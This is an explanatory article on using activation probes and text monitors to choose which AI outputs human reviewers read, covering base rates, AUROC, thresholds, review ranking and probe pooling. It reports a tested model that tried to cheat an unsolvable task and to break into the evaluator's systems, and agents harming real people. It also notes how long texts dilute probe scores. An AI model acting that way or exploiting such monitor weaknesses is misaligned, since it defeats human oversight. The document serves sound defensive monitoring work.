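# Using a model's internal signals to choose which outputs people review

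## Why must human review be rationed, and what can guide the choice?

Companies that run large AI models employ people to read some of the models' outputs and find the few that are dangerous or badly wrong. Here, one output can be a single reply, a whole conversation, or everything an AI agent did on one task. (An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by browsing the web or running code.) The models produce far more than any staff can read, so companies need a way to choose the small share that people review.

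Consider a hypothetical provider whose models produce 10 million outputs a day, 100 of them harmful, and whose staff have a review budget of 500 outputs a day. If the reviewers chose outputs at random, each would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. They would find one harmful output about every 200 days, out of the 20,000 produced in that time. To do better, the provider needs some indication of which outputs are suspect before anyone reads them. Automatic systems called monitors provide this.

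### What reviewers look for

Some harmful outputs come from misuse, where a user gets the model to help with something the provider forbids, such as a phishing campaign. An outsider can cause much the same harm by planting instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) argue in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that monitors should watch the agent's actions in both cases, since only the agent can carry out the harm.

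In other cases, a model acts harmfully without being asked to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. Reviewers also look for plain mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder while tidying up.

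A reviewer who confirms a problem can close an account, stop an agent or hand the case to investigators, and the verdict can serve as a labelled example for the next version of the monitor. Sometimes the consequences go well beyond one output, as when AISI paused its riskiest tests after agents in a cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring the institute introduced before resuming most of its work.

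AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) argues that monitoring matters now because agents take on open-ended tasks in areas like national infrastructure and finance, and the harm an agent can do grows with its access. It adds that many monitoring techniques are new and nobody knows their limits well. The primer defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability seems to be getting worse. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models before release and found many of the properties behind it weakening, some faster than they had expected.

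### What a monitor reads

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and transforms those numbers layer by layer before it picks the next token. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and users never see them. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI lists activations as one of four places where overseers can look, along with the model's written reasoning, its actions in the outside world and its messages to other AI systems.

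An activation probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. Developers train it on labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless ones, until it can predict the label from the activations. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes began as a tool for finding out what information a network holds and where, and later became safety monitors. Much of their appeal is that they need little extra computation, since the model has to compute its activations anyway. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, detected no delay from copying out one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model when the model handled one request at a time. Activations can also separate cases that look the same in the text. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, where the denial is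 true for one and a lie for the other. A probe separated the two sets of denials almost perfectly.

A text classifier uses only the words and actions in an output, not the model's activations. It can be a small filter or a full-sized language model instructed to rate how suspicious a transcript looks. The large version takes more compute because a second model must process the whole text again, but it is now standard for agents. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls it typical for one frontier agent to monitor another, and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of agents that developers run internally. A provider can also combine text classifiers with activation probes, as in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), where the probes form the bottom layer and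 human responders the top.

Both kinds of monitor give each output a risk score, which is higher for more suspect outputs. The scale is a convention and varies between papers. The monitors of Pramod and colleagues score from 1 to 10, while the text monitors of Hollinsworth and colleagues score from 0 to 100.

The provider then picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every output that scores above it. Unless the monitor is perfect, a lower threshold catches more of the harmful outputs but also flags more harmless ones. When AISI looked for cheating in its tests, it revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, so it treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

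### Why most flags are false

Suppose the provider's monitor flags 90% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones. The 90% is its recall and the 1% its false-positive rate. Both sound good. Here is one day's traffic:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99,999 | 100,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,911 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 100,089 flagged outputs are harmful. This share is the monitor's precision, and it comes to 0.09%, or fewer than 1 flag in 1,000. The trouble is prevalence, the share of all outputs that are harmful, which is just 0.001% here. Writing π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate,

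$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

When harm is very rare, this is roughly π times r/f. A flag from this monitor therefore makes an output about 90 times as likely to be harmful as it was before. But if the initial probability was 1 in 100,000, the probability after a flag is still only about 0.09%.

Benchmarks make this easy to miss. One part of the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues has 582 harmful and 583 harmless transcripts, so the same monitor, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would have a precision of 99% there. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in the real world, and they report recall at a false-positive rate below 10% rather than measures that shift with prevalence. For the provider in the example, though, a 10% false-positive rate would mean a million false alarms a day. Medical screening has the same difficulty. *Development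 and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, warns that even a low false-positive rate can produce a prohibitive number of false alarms.

If reviewers checked a random 500 of the 100,089 flags each day, they would find a harmful output roughly every other day. That is 90 times better than sampling from all the traffic, but it would still miss more than 99% of the harmful outputs. For reviewers to check every flag, including the 90 real cases, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0041%, or 410 false alarms in 10 million outputs. Even then, about four flags in five would be false. This assumes recall stays at 90%, which is optimistic because a threshold high enough to exclude nearly all the harmless outputs will usually exclude some harmful ones too.

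The rate also depends on what counts as one output. Gao points out that if a monitor scores a harmless task n times, with a false-positive rate of p each time and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If ten independent scores each have a 5% chance of flagging a harmless output, the chance that at least one flags it is about 40%. Similarly, a monitor that met the 0.005% false-positive target on single steps would flag about 1% of harmless 200-step agent runs, and the provider would again have more flags than people could review.

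### Why not just block everything the monitor flags?

Software can block outputs without a reviewer, withholding a reply or stopping an agent's next action as soon as a score crosses the threshold, at any hour and in any volume. Taylor and colleagues describe this as a core approach to overseeing agents. Speed matters because an agent can do harm before anyone reviews its work. In one transcript from Pramod and colleagues, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails out the stolen data at message 68. A flag at message 71 is too late to prevent any of this. Human review is slow, so it will often come too late as well. It can still establish what happened and stop the next harm, but each case uses up part of the review budget.

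Mistakes in automatic blocking burden users rather than reviewers. At a 1% false-positive rate, the provider would refuse about 100,000 harmless outputs a day without anyone checking whether the monitor was right. Users may tolerate one wrong refusal in a hundred in a chat window, but that rate is harder to accept when a block ends a long job halfway through. If the same outputs were sent to a review team, it would receive 200 times more than it can read. A threshold that suits automatic blocking can therefore be useless for choosing what to review, and a provider that does both will probably want a separate threshold for each. It can also combine the two by blocking an output immediately and letting a person decide later whether to lift the block.

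### Why a high AUROC does not settle the matter

Researchers usually sum up a monitor in a single number, the AUROC. This is the chance that a random harmful output scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

Here S⁺ is the score of the harmful output and S⁻ is the score of the harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold.

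A provider with 500 reviews can use only the far left edge of the ROC curve, where the false-positive rate is between zero and 0.005%. Recall in that range could be anything from 0% to 100%, but this would change the AUROC by at most 0.00005, because the range covers only that fraction of the horizontal axis.

Two hypothetical monitors show how misleading AUROC can be. The first scores every harmful output higher than exactly 98% of the harmless ones, so its AUROC is 0.98. But the other 2% of harmless outputs, about 200,000 a day, score higher than all the harmful ones, so the top 500 contain no harmful outputs. The second monitor scores 60% of the harmful outputs above everything else and can't distinguish the other 40% from harmless outputs. Its AUROC is only 0.80, but its top 500 contain at least 60 of the day's 100 harmful outputs. Two monitors with the same AUROC can also behave quite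 differently, as *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) notes for industrial fault detection, because differently shaped curves can have the same area under them.

Real monitors also show this gap. Gao set thresholds on separate data, aiming to keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%. On a test of whether a user's input involves high stakes, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64% of the positive cases, with an actual false-positive rate of 0.7%. On a test of whether an agent would carry out an instruction planted in a tool's result, a probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts. At the 5% setting, it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one of up to ten attempts went wrong. Gao had required at least 40 such cases in advance, and the test fell short of that, so the result is better read as a warning than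 as an estimate of how probes usually perform.

The AUROC can also understate the difference between two monitors. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested monitors that scored each step taken by agents pursuing a hidden side task. In one set of environments, the strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 and the strongest text monitors 0.977. But at a 1% false-positive rate, on the agent where the gap was widest, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a text monitor built on the model Kimi K3.

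These comparisons use false-positive rates of 1% or 5%, and the provider needs one 200 to 1,000 times lower. Just finding the right threshold takes a good deal of data. Gao gives the minimum number m of independent harmless cases needed to be confident, with error probability δ, that the false-positive rate stays below α:

$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a threshold flags no more than 5% of harmless outputs takes at least 59 harmless examples. For a rate of 0.005%, it takes about 60,000. A large provider sees that much traffic in under ten minutes, though outputs from the same user are hardly independent. A benchmark with a few hundred harmless examples is too small to certify such a threshold. Measuring recall at that threshold is even harder because it requires a good sample of real harmful outputs, which the provider is struggling to find.

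### Scores that mean what they say

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the provider squared every score between 0 and 1, the order and the AUROC would stay the same, but a 0.9 would now read 0.81. For some decisions the number itself matters, and then the provider wants calibrated scores, meaning scores that match frequencies: of all the outputs scored 0.2, about 20% are harmful. (Gao uses "calibration" differently, for the step of setting a threshold on held-out data.)

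A monitor's scores can also mislead when harmful outputs are rarer in real traffic than in the data used to calibrate it. Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced their training data so that half of the 163,016 transcripts contain a knowing falsehood, which is a sensible way to teach a probe the difference. But suppose a monitor calibrated on such balanced data gives an output a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. In the provider's traffic, the starting odds of harm are 1 to 99,999 instead of even, so the same evidence means the output has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. The provider can correct for this if it knows the prevalence and if harmful and harmless outputs otherwise resemble those in the training data. Once the scores are calibrated, their sum over any 500 outputs is the number of harmful ones reviewers should expect to find among them.

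## If the risk scores were right, which outputs should people read?

Suppose the provider's monitor produces calibrated scores and nobody changes their behaviour in response to the review rule. If every harm were equally bad and every review took equally long, reviewers should read the 500 outputs with the highest scores, because those would contain the most harmful ones on average. But a spam message does far less damage than an attack on a hospital, and a 200-step agent run takes much longer to read than a short reply.

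### Harm prevented per minute

For each output i, let p be the probability that it is harmful, s the severity of the harm, d the chance that a reviewer would recognise it, and m the share of the harm that a review could still prevent. The expected value of a review is then

$$v_i = p_i \, s_i \, d_i \, m_i$$

If the review takes t minutes and the staff have T minutes in total, the provider wants the set of outputs R that solves

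$$\max_R \sum_{i \in R} v_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in R} t_i \le T$$

People prevent the most harm by ranking outputs by v/t, the harm prevented per minute, and reading from the top until time runs out. If a plan skips an output with a higher v/t to read one with a lower v/t, moving a minute from the second to the first would prevent more harm.

Suppose the monitor gives a reply a 0.2 probability of being spam, with severity 1, and the reply takes 2 minutes to review. It also gives an agent run a 0.01 probability of being an attack on a hospital network, with severity 100, and the run takes 5 minutes to review. Assume a reviewer would recognise and prevent all the harm in both cases. Reviewing the reply prevents an expected 0.2 × 1 / 2 = 0.1 units of harm per minute, and reviewing the agent run prevents 0.01 × 100 / 5 = 0.2, so the agent run goes first even though it is 20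 times less likely to be harmful.

This argument assumes that reviews can be split, but half a review is usually worth nothing. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that when reviews are indivisible and take different amounts of time, ranking them by value per minute is only a shortcut. The exact method is to solve the knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of whole items that fits in a limited space. With ten minutes left, for example, the ranking would choose a 6-minute review worth 6.6 over two 5-minute reviews worth 5 each. The loss is never more than the value of the one review that no longer fits, so a team that does 500 reviews a day can mostly ignore it.

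The v/t of the last output reviewed measures how much harm each extra minute of review would prevent. If it is 0.02 per minute, another hour would prevent about 1.2 units of harm. Economists call this the shadow price of the budget. If we write it as λ, the rule is to review an output when v is greater than λt. The provider can also use the shadow price to decide where reviewers should work. If the team that reads Spanish stops at 0.05 and the team that reads English stops at 0.02, moving bilingual reviewers to the Spanish queue would prevent more harm.

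Social media companies arrived at much the same rule. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper on Facebook's review queues, defines "review value" as the bad experiences a review prevents relative to its cost and effort, and sets the goal of maximising it for a fixed supply of reviewer time. Meta lists severity, virality and likelihood of violation as its three main factors. Before it adopted this approach, its reviewers spent most of their time on posts users had reported, many of them minor or plainly harmless.

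### Severity and preventable harm

Severity weights can easily dominate the ranking. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) in which each level is several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means five, a level-4 case should count 125 times as much as a level-1 case, but a provider that used the level numbers as weights would count it only 4 times as much.

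Large weights also magnify errors in small probabilities. In the example above, the agent run ranks below the spam reply if its true probability is under 0.005 instead of 0.01, and few monitors are accurate enough to distinguish the two probabilities. So it is no longer enough for the scores to be in the right order. If the monitor reported the squares of the true probabilities, spam would still score above the agent run, but the value per minute would be 0.02 for the spam and 0.002 for the agent run, and the reviewers would read the spam first.

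The preventable share depends mostly on timing. It is close to 1 for an agent that software has paused for review, but it may be close to 0 for an email that has already been sent, unless closing the account would stop the next one. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for social media posts, which do more harm the more people see them. It describes three rankings that platforms use: the probability of a violation alone, that probability times the latest period's views, and that probability times the predicted remaining views. Predicted remaining views come closest to the preventable harm in the formula, but ranking by them can still go wrong when waiting would reveal more information.

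In the paper's example, reviewers can check one post per period, and each period brings one text post and one video. An unreviewed text post causes 2 units of harm per period for five periods, or 10 in total. An unreviewed video causes 3 units in its first period. It then has an even chance of going viral, which adds 6 units in each of the next four periods, or causing no further harm. Its expected harm is therefore 15 units, so ranking by remaining harm always selects the new video. The text posts are never reviewed, and they cause 10 units of harm per period. Letting each video run for one period and reviewing it only if it goes viral works better. Each video then causes 3 units of harm, but half the review slots are free for text posts, so total harm falls to an average of 8 units per period.

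Gocmen and colleagues turn this into a ranking that caps the predicted remaining views, adds the latest views, and multiplies the result by the probability of a violation. They cap the prediction because a reviewer can always step in later, which would take one review. The full version of the method uses a linear program to calculate the shadow price of that review. They tested the simpler version on real YouTube view histories with made-up violation probabilities, and it needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours than existing rankings to prevent the same number of violating views. A provider could similarly let an agent it has doubts about take one more step before sending it to a reviewer, provided that step cannot do anything irreversible.

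Some problems are also easier to fix than others. Park and colleagues built 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them with planted errors, and allowed 144 reviews. Nearly every review went to a wrong answer, whether they ranked answers by risk alone or by risk, repairability and severity together. But the available evidence was enough to correct only about 43 of the errors reviewed under the risk ranking, compared with 102 under the combined ranking.

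The result depends heavily on the setup, since Park and colleagues assigned the repairability and severity ratings by type of error, and the type also largely determined which errors counted as repairable. Still, when they randomly shifted the ratings behind repairability by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the combined ranking won 84% of the time. But it also left more severe errors unread, including every answer that overstated the scope of a finding, because these were hard to repair. That would often be a mistake in safety reviews, because a reviewer who can't repair a dangerous output can still withhold it. The study's main measure doesn't count withholding as a benefit.

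### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

A classic result in statistics covers the simpler case in which all harmful outputs count the same. Menzel (2009), in *14.30 Introduction to Statistical Methods in Economics Lecture Notes 22*, states it for a test between two fully specified hypotheses. Here, they are that an output is harmless and that it is harmful. Let x be the evidence the monitor has about an output, f₀(x) the probability density of that evidence among harmless outputs, and f_A(x) its density among harmful ones. The lemma concerns the rule

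$$\text{flag the output if } \frac{f_0(x)}{f_A(x)} < k$$

The monitor should flag an output when the likelihood ratio f_A/f₀ exceeds a threshold k, which sets the false-positive rate. No other rule with the same false-positive rate has higher recall.

The proof essentially repeats the value-per-minute argument. *The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), a blog post, explains it in marginal terms. Adding a small region of evidence around x to the "flag" zone raises recall in proportion to f_A(x) and false positives in proportion to f₀(x). With a fixed allowance of false positives, the best plan is to add the regions with the highest ratio of recall to false positives first, until the allowance runs out. The likelihood ratio at the cutoff is the shadow price, meaning the recall gained per unit of extra allowance.

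The ratio matters, rather than the difference, because it determines how many false alarms reviewers get for each harmful output they catch. Suppose that attempts to switch off logging appear in 10% of harmful outputs and 0.01% of harmless ones, that urgent requests for passwords appear in 20% and 0.1%, and that no output contains both. The password requests show the larger difference, but in the provider's traffic, flagging them would catch 20 harmful outputs a day and raise 10,000 false alarms, or 500 for each one caught. Flagging the logging attempts would catch 10 and raise 1,000 false alarms, or 100 for each one caught. The provider should therefore flag the logging attempts first.

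With f_A(x) in place of recall and f₀(x) in place of the false-positive rate, the earlier formula for precision gives the probability that an output with evidence x is harmful. That probability rises with the likelihood ratio, so ranking by calibrated risk score or by likelihood ratio gives the same order. Ranking by value per minute also gives this order if severity, recognisability, preventable share and review time are the same for every output. It orders the spam reply and the hospital attack differently because the lemma gives every harmful output equal weight.

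The lemma also assumes a limit on false alarms, whereas the provider has a limit on all reviews. Pramod and colleagues point out that the two limits are nearly the same when harm is rare, because most flagged outputs are then harmless.

### Fixed thresholds and surges in traffic

The provider could calculate the cutoff once and flag every output above it, but the number of outputs to review would then vary with traffic. Reading the top k outputs of each batch instead keeps the workload constant by letting the cutoff change from batch to batch.

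Suppose a fixed threshold normally flags 500 outputs a day, which is as many as the reviewers can read, and then a product launch doubles the traffic. Of the 1,000 flagged outputs, 500 have a 0.2 probability of being harmful and 500 have a 0.05 probability. If the reviewers work in order of arrival, they will read about 250 from each group and find around 62 harmful outputs. They would find about 100 by reading the 500 with the higher probability. On a quiet day with 250 flags, half the reviewers' time goes unused even though the outputs just below the threshold are worth reading.

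With top k, the provider can't know the top 500 of the day until the day is over. By then, an agent flagged in the morning may have finished its work. Hourly batches of about 21 reviews would cut the delay, but reviewers would read weak cases in quiet hours and skip strong ones in busy hours.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticise the usual practice of using two fixed thresholds, where software removes posts that score above the upper one, keeps posts that score below the lower one and sends the rest to people. Their method sends a post to people only if the expected loss from leaving it to the software exceeds the estimated harm from lengthening the queue. It estimates that harm from the number of similar posts already waiting, so a post needs a higher expected loss to be sent when the queue is longer. They cite figures showing that Facebook had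 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023, or about 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

Keeping every reviewer busy all the time can also delay decisions. In one simulation, Makhijani and colleagues moved a queue to another office, which raised the share of time reviewers were busy from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average wait for a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343 seconds. A provider that wants to stop harm in progress should probably leave some slack and fill it with less urgent reviews.

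### When too many outputs get the top score

Many monitors rate risk from 1 to 10, and no threshold can separate two outputs that both score 10. Pramod and colleagues point out that if a share φ of harmless outputs gets the highest possible score, even the strictest threshold flags all of them, so the false-positive rate can't go below φ unless the monitor flags nothing. If φ is larger than the highest rate the provider can accept, the monitor has no usable threshold.

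For the provider in the example, φ has to stay below about 0.005%. Suppose all 100 harmful outputs and 0.1% of harmless ones score 10. The AUROC would be at least 0.999, but about 10,100 outputs would be tied for 500 reviews. Choosing 500 of them at random would find about 5 harmful outputs a day.

This happens with real monitors at much looser budgets. In the tests by Pramod and colleagues, four monitors with worked examples in their prompts gave the top score to between 10% and 31% of harmless transcripts. None of the four had a usable threshold at a 10% false-positive rate, although two had an AUROC above 0.9. At a 2% rate, five of six pairings of a main monitor prompt and a type of attack had no usable threshold.

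Coarse scores limit the choice of threshold even when they don't cluster at the top. One monitor built on Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each transcript a single whole-number score. A threshold of 9 flagged 13.7% of harmless transcripts, while a threshold of 10 flagged none of them and caught 55% of the harmful ones, with no setting in between. The test used only 290 transcripts in all, far too few to show a false-positive rate as low as 0.005%.

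The provider can get finer scores by averaging several ratings of the same output, as Pramod and colleagues did with five ratings for the models they ran themselves, but this helps only if the extra decimals are informative. The provider can also use another signal to order the tied outputs. Otherwise, it needs a rule for breaking ties. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which compares ways of choosing among 26,710 automatic judgments for review, draws at random from those tied at the cutoff. *PairAudit* (2026), a method for reviewing the verdicts of a frozen classifier, breaks ties by ID number. That makes the choice repeatable, but if IDs follow the order of arrival, for example, it would always favour outputs from the same part of the day.

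### The tenth review of the same campaign

When outputs resemble each other, the value of one review depends on the others, contrary to the assumption so far. Suppose an account sends 200 nearly identical messages, each with a probability of 0.3 of being part of a scam, and the next outputs on the list are 500 unrelated ones, each with a probability of 0.1 of being harmful. If reviewers rank outputs individually, they will use 200 of the day's 500 reviews on the one account and 300 on the unrelated outputs. If a single review shows what the account is doing, they could instead read one of its messages and 499 unrelated outputs, and would find about 20 more harmful outputs among the extra 199.

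A single review may not settle it, because reviewers make mistakes. Let p be the probability that the whole campaign is harmful, S the harm that closing it down would prevent, and d the chance that any one review recognises it. If the reviewers' misses are independent, the k-th review adds

$$p \, S \, d \, (1-d)^{k-1}$$

With d = 0.8, a second review is worth a fifth as much as the first, and a tenth is worth less than a millionth as much. If reviewers tend to miss the same things, repeat reviews are worth even less. The provider should therefore group outputs by account or pattern, rank the groups by how much one more review of each would add, and update the ranking after every verdict.

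Grouping also makes harmless verdicts more useful. If a popular coding tool sets off the monitor 3,000 times a day with the same standard prompt, a few reviews could clear nearly all of those flags. But a mistaken verdict would then apply to the whole group. For example, someone may take over an account halfway through the day, so finding a morning message harmless does not clear everything the account does in the afternoon.

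*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) shows that it can be better to check a related item first, even when an unrelated item is more likely to be a target. In its example, two linked items are either both targets, with probability ε, or both not, and one separate item is a target with a higher probability δ. A searcher can check two items. Starting with the separate item finds ε + δ targets on average. Starting with a linked item finds 2ε + (1 − ε)δ, because after a hit the searcher knows the other linked item is a target, and after a miss they can still check the separate item. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, that is 0.64 targets instead of 0.5. The paper also proves that a search that looks further ahead can outperform a more short-sighted one by any factor, given a suitable arrangement of linked items.

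Their searcher gets credit for every target it checks, so it benefits from reading more of the group after a hit. A provider that can shut down a whole campaign after one confirmed case should instead move on to other groups. In both situations, it can be worth reading one member of a large group early.

Platforms deal with exact copies too. Makhijani and colleagues mention that two users who report the same post at different times create two separate review jobs. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), automation helps the company act on identical reports so that its teams don't review the same thing repeatedly.

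### Catching harm, correcting verdicts and learning

All of this assumes that reviews are meant to catch harm. Providers also use reviews to correct automatic decisions and to learn what is in their traffic, and the best outputs to read for those purposes are different.

Suppose software blocks every output with a probability of harm above 0.5 and lets the rest through. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a review is most useful where the software is most likely to be wrong, which is near 0.5. *PairAudit* uses this kind of ranking as its baseline, scoring each item by one minus the probability of its most likely class, and aims to correct more errors with the same number of reviews. The baseline puts outputs below 0.5 in the same order as ranking by risk, but reverses the order above 0.5. Ranking by risk puts an output at 0.98 near the top, but the software has already blocked that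 output, and a review has only a 2% chance of changing the decision.

The most useful point shifts when the mistakes have different costs. If missing a harmful output costs a and blocking a harmless one costs b, the expected loss without a review is

$$\min\{\,p\,a,\ (1-p)\,b\,\}$$

A review is most valuable when the risk p equals b/(a + b), where a is the harm of a miss and b is the harm of a wrong block. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong block, the software should block every output with a risk above 1%, and the outputs closest to 1% are most worth reviewing. Lykouris and Weng use a similar loss and add that a type of post that looks clearly harmless on average may deserve more reviews than a borderline type if individual posts of the first type vary a lot.

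Learning about the traffic as a whole requires another selection. Reviewing the 500 highest-scoring outputs reveals little about the other 9,999,500, including any harmful ones the monitor missed. Garnett and colleagues treat estimating the share of targets as a separate problem from finding them, and to estimate it they choose the items that would most reduce uncertainty in the total count. Random audits, which ignore the scores, also serve this purpose. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) considers a firm that must divide human checks among many AI-assisted tasks without knowing beforehand where the AI is reliable. The firm also needs several human labels for each task because people's labels vary.

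In principle, the provider should divide its reviewers' time so that an extra minute would do as much good for one purpose as for another. This is hard because the benefit of learning comes later, through better monitors, and is difficult to compare with harm prevented today. Lykouris and Weng handle this with a separate priority queue for posts whose labels would most improve the software's later decisions. They allow only one post in that queue at a time, so learning never takes up too much of the reviewers' capacity.

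## How does a probe turn a model's internal activity into a risk score?

An activation probe can give each of the provider's 10 million daily outputs a risk score. The simplest probe multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

### From activations to a score

Developers first choose which layer of the model to read, usually by trial. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared the layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open 80-layer model. Accuracy rose until layer 30 and then slowly fell. They used layer 31, which had performed best in an earlier run of the same test. Google's probes for its Gemini models read a layer halfway through the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a probe that reads every layer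 at once and performs worse when limited to fewer layers.

Developers then run labelled texts through the model and save the activations. A text of S tokens gives S lists of numbers, a₁ to a_S, and in Llama-3.3-70B each list has 8,192 entries. The probe has a matching list of weights, θ, so it can give each token a score:

$$z_s = \theta^\top a_s$$

Next, it pools the token scores into one number f for the whole text. Finally, it adds a constant b and applies the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

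$$\text{risk score} = \sigma(f+b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f+b)}}$$

A total of 0 becomes a score of 0.5, a total of 2 becomes 0.88 and a total of −2 becomes 0.12.

Training finds the values of θ and b that make the scores fit the labels. If p is the score and y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, the usual loss for each text is

$$-\,y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

This loss is largest when the probe gives a confident but wrong score. Training the probe does not change the language model. Once McKenzie and colleagues had saved the activations, training a probe took at most two hours on a single graphics chip.

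### One harmful passage in a long text

The simplest way to pool is to take the mean of the token scores:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} z_s$$

Softmax pooling gives more weight to tokens with higher scores:

$$f_{\text{softmax}} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} w_s z_s, \qquad w_s = \frac{e^{z_s/\varphi}}{\sum_{t} e^{z_t/\varphi}}$$

With a small φ, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token, and with a large φ the result is close to the mean. Attention pooling learns two lists of weights. One, θ_q, sets how much each token counts, and the other, θ_v, sets its score:

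$$f_{\text{attention}} = \frac{\sum_{s} e^{\theta_q^\top a_s}\,\theta_v^\top a_s}{\sum_{s} e^{\theta_q^\top a_s}}$$

An attention probe can therefore learn to ignore greetings and boilerplate, whatever their scores.

All three are weighted averages, so a long enough text can drown out a short harmful passage. Suppose a text contains a 50-token harmful passage in which every token scores 6, while every other token scores −2, and b is 0. Suppose also that attention gives each harmful token about 55 times the weight of a harmless one. Without the passage, the text would have a risk score of 0.12. With it, the scores are:

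| Pooling | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Softmax, φ = 5 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Attention | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Highest single token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The passage barely changes the mean score, even in the shortest text. Attention weighting makes the passage detectable there, but not in much longer texts, because giving its tokens 55 times the weight has little effect when harmless tokens outnumber them 20,000 to one.

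Using only the highest token score solves this problem, but it makes false alarms more likely as texts get longer. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, independently of the others, a harmless text of a million tokens would have a 63% chance of setting it off.

### Why the extra cost is tiny

Since the model has already computed the activations, a probe adds only the multiplication and pooling. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their attention probe takes 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 operations per token. A separate 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. If the provider's outputs averaged 1,000 tokens, a chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second could do a day's arithmetic for the probe in 0.16 seconds, but would need 44 hours for the 8-billion-parameter model. Real systems are slower, since moving the data also takes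 time. The estimate leaves out training and the cost of labels.

Probes that read every layer also take little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that one for Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token, assuming the model has 46 layers of 4,096 numbers. McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers of 5,376 numbers for the same model, which would raise the estimate to about 667,000. Both figures are negligible compared with the roughly 55 billion operations per token that the model itself uses.

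Attention pooling might seem to require going back over the whole text after each new token, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows that it doesn't. The probe only has to keep its current average A and the total weight Z so far. When a token arrives with weight e^q and score v, it updates them:

$$Z_n = Z_{n-1}+e^{q_n}, \qquad A_n = A_{n-1}+\frac{e^{q_n}}{Z_n}\,(v_n-A_{n-1})$$

This makes it practical to score an agent's run while it is in progress. But it requires access to the activations, so an outside auditor who has only the text can't use it.

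### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect high-stakes conversations, where the model's answers or actions could have serious real-world consequences. Both a patient asking for medical advice and someone planning a crime count, so a high score does not mean anyone has done anything wrong.

The researchers had GPT-4o write the training data. When they asked it directly for high- and low-stakes messages, particular words made the two kinds too easy to tell apart. So they first had it write pairs of situations in the same setting, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, such as students who discover that a chemical plant is dumping waste and students who are losing interest in a compost project. It then wrote messages that people in each situation might send, in different tones, lengths, styles and languages. The researchers dropped messages with middling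 or uncertain stakes, along with those that a word-counting classifier could label too easily, which left 8,000 messages.

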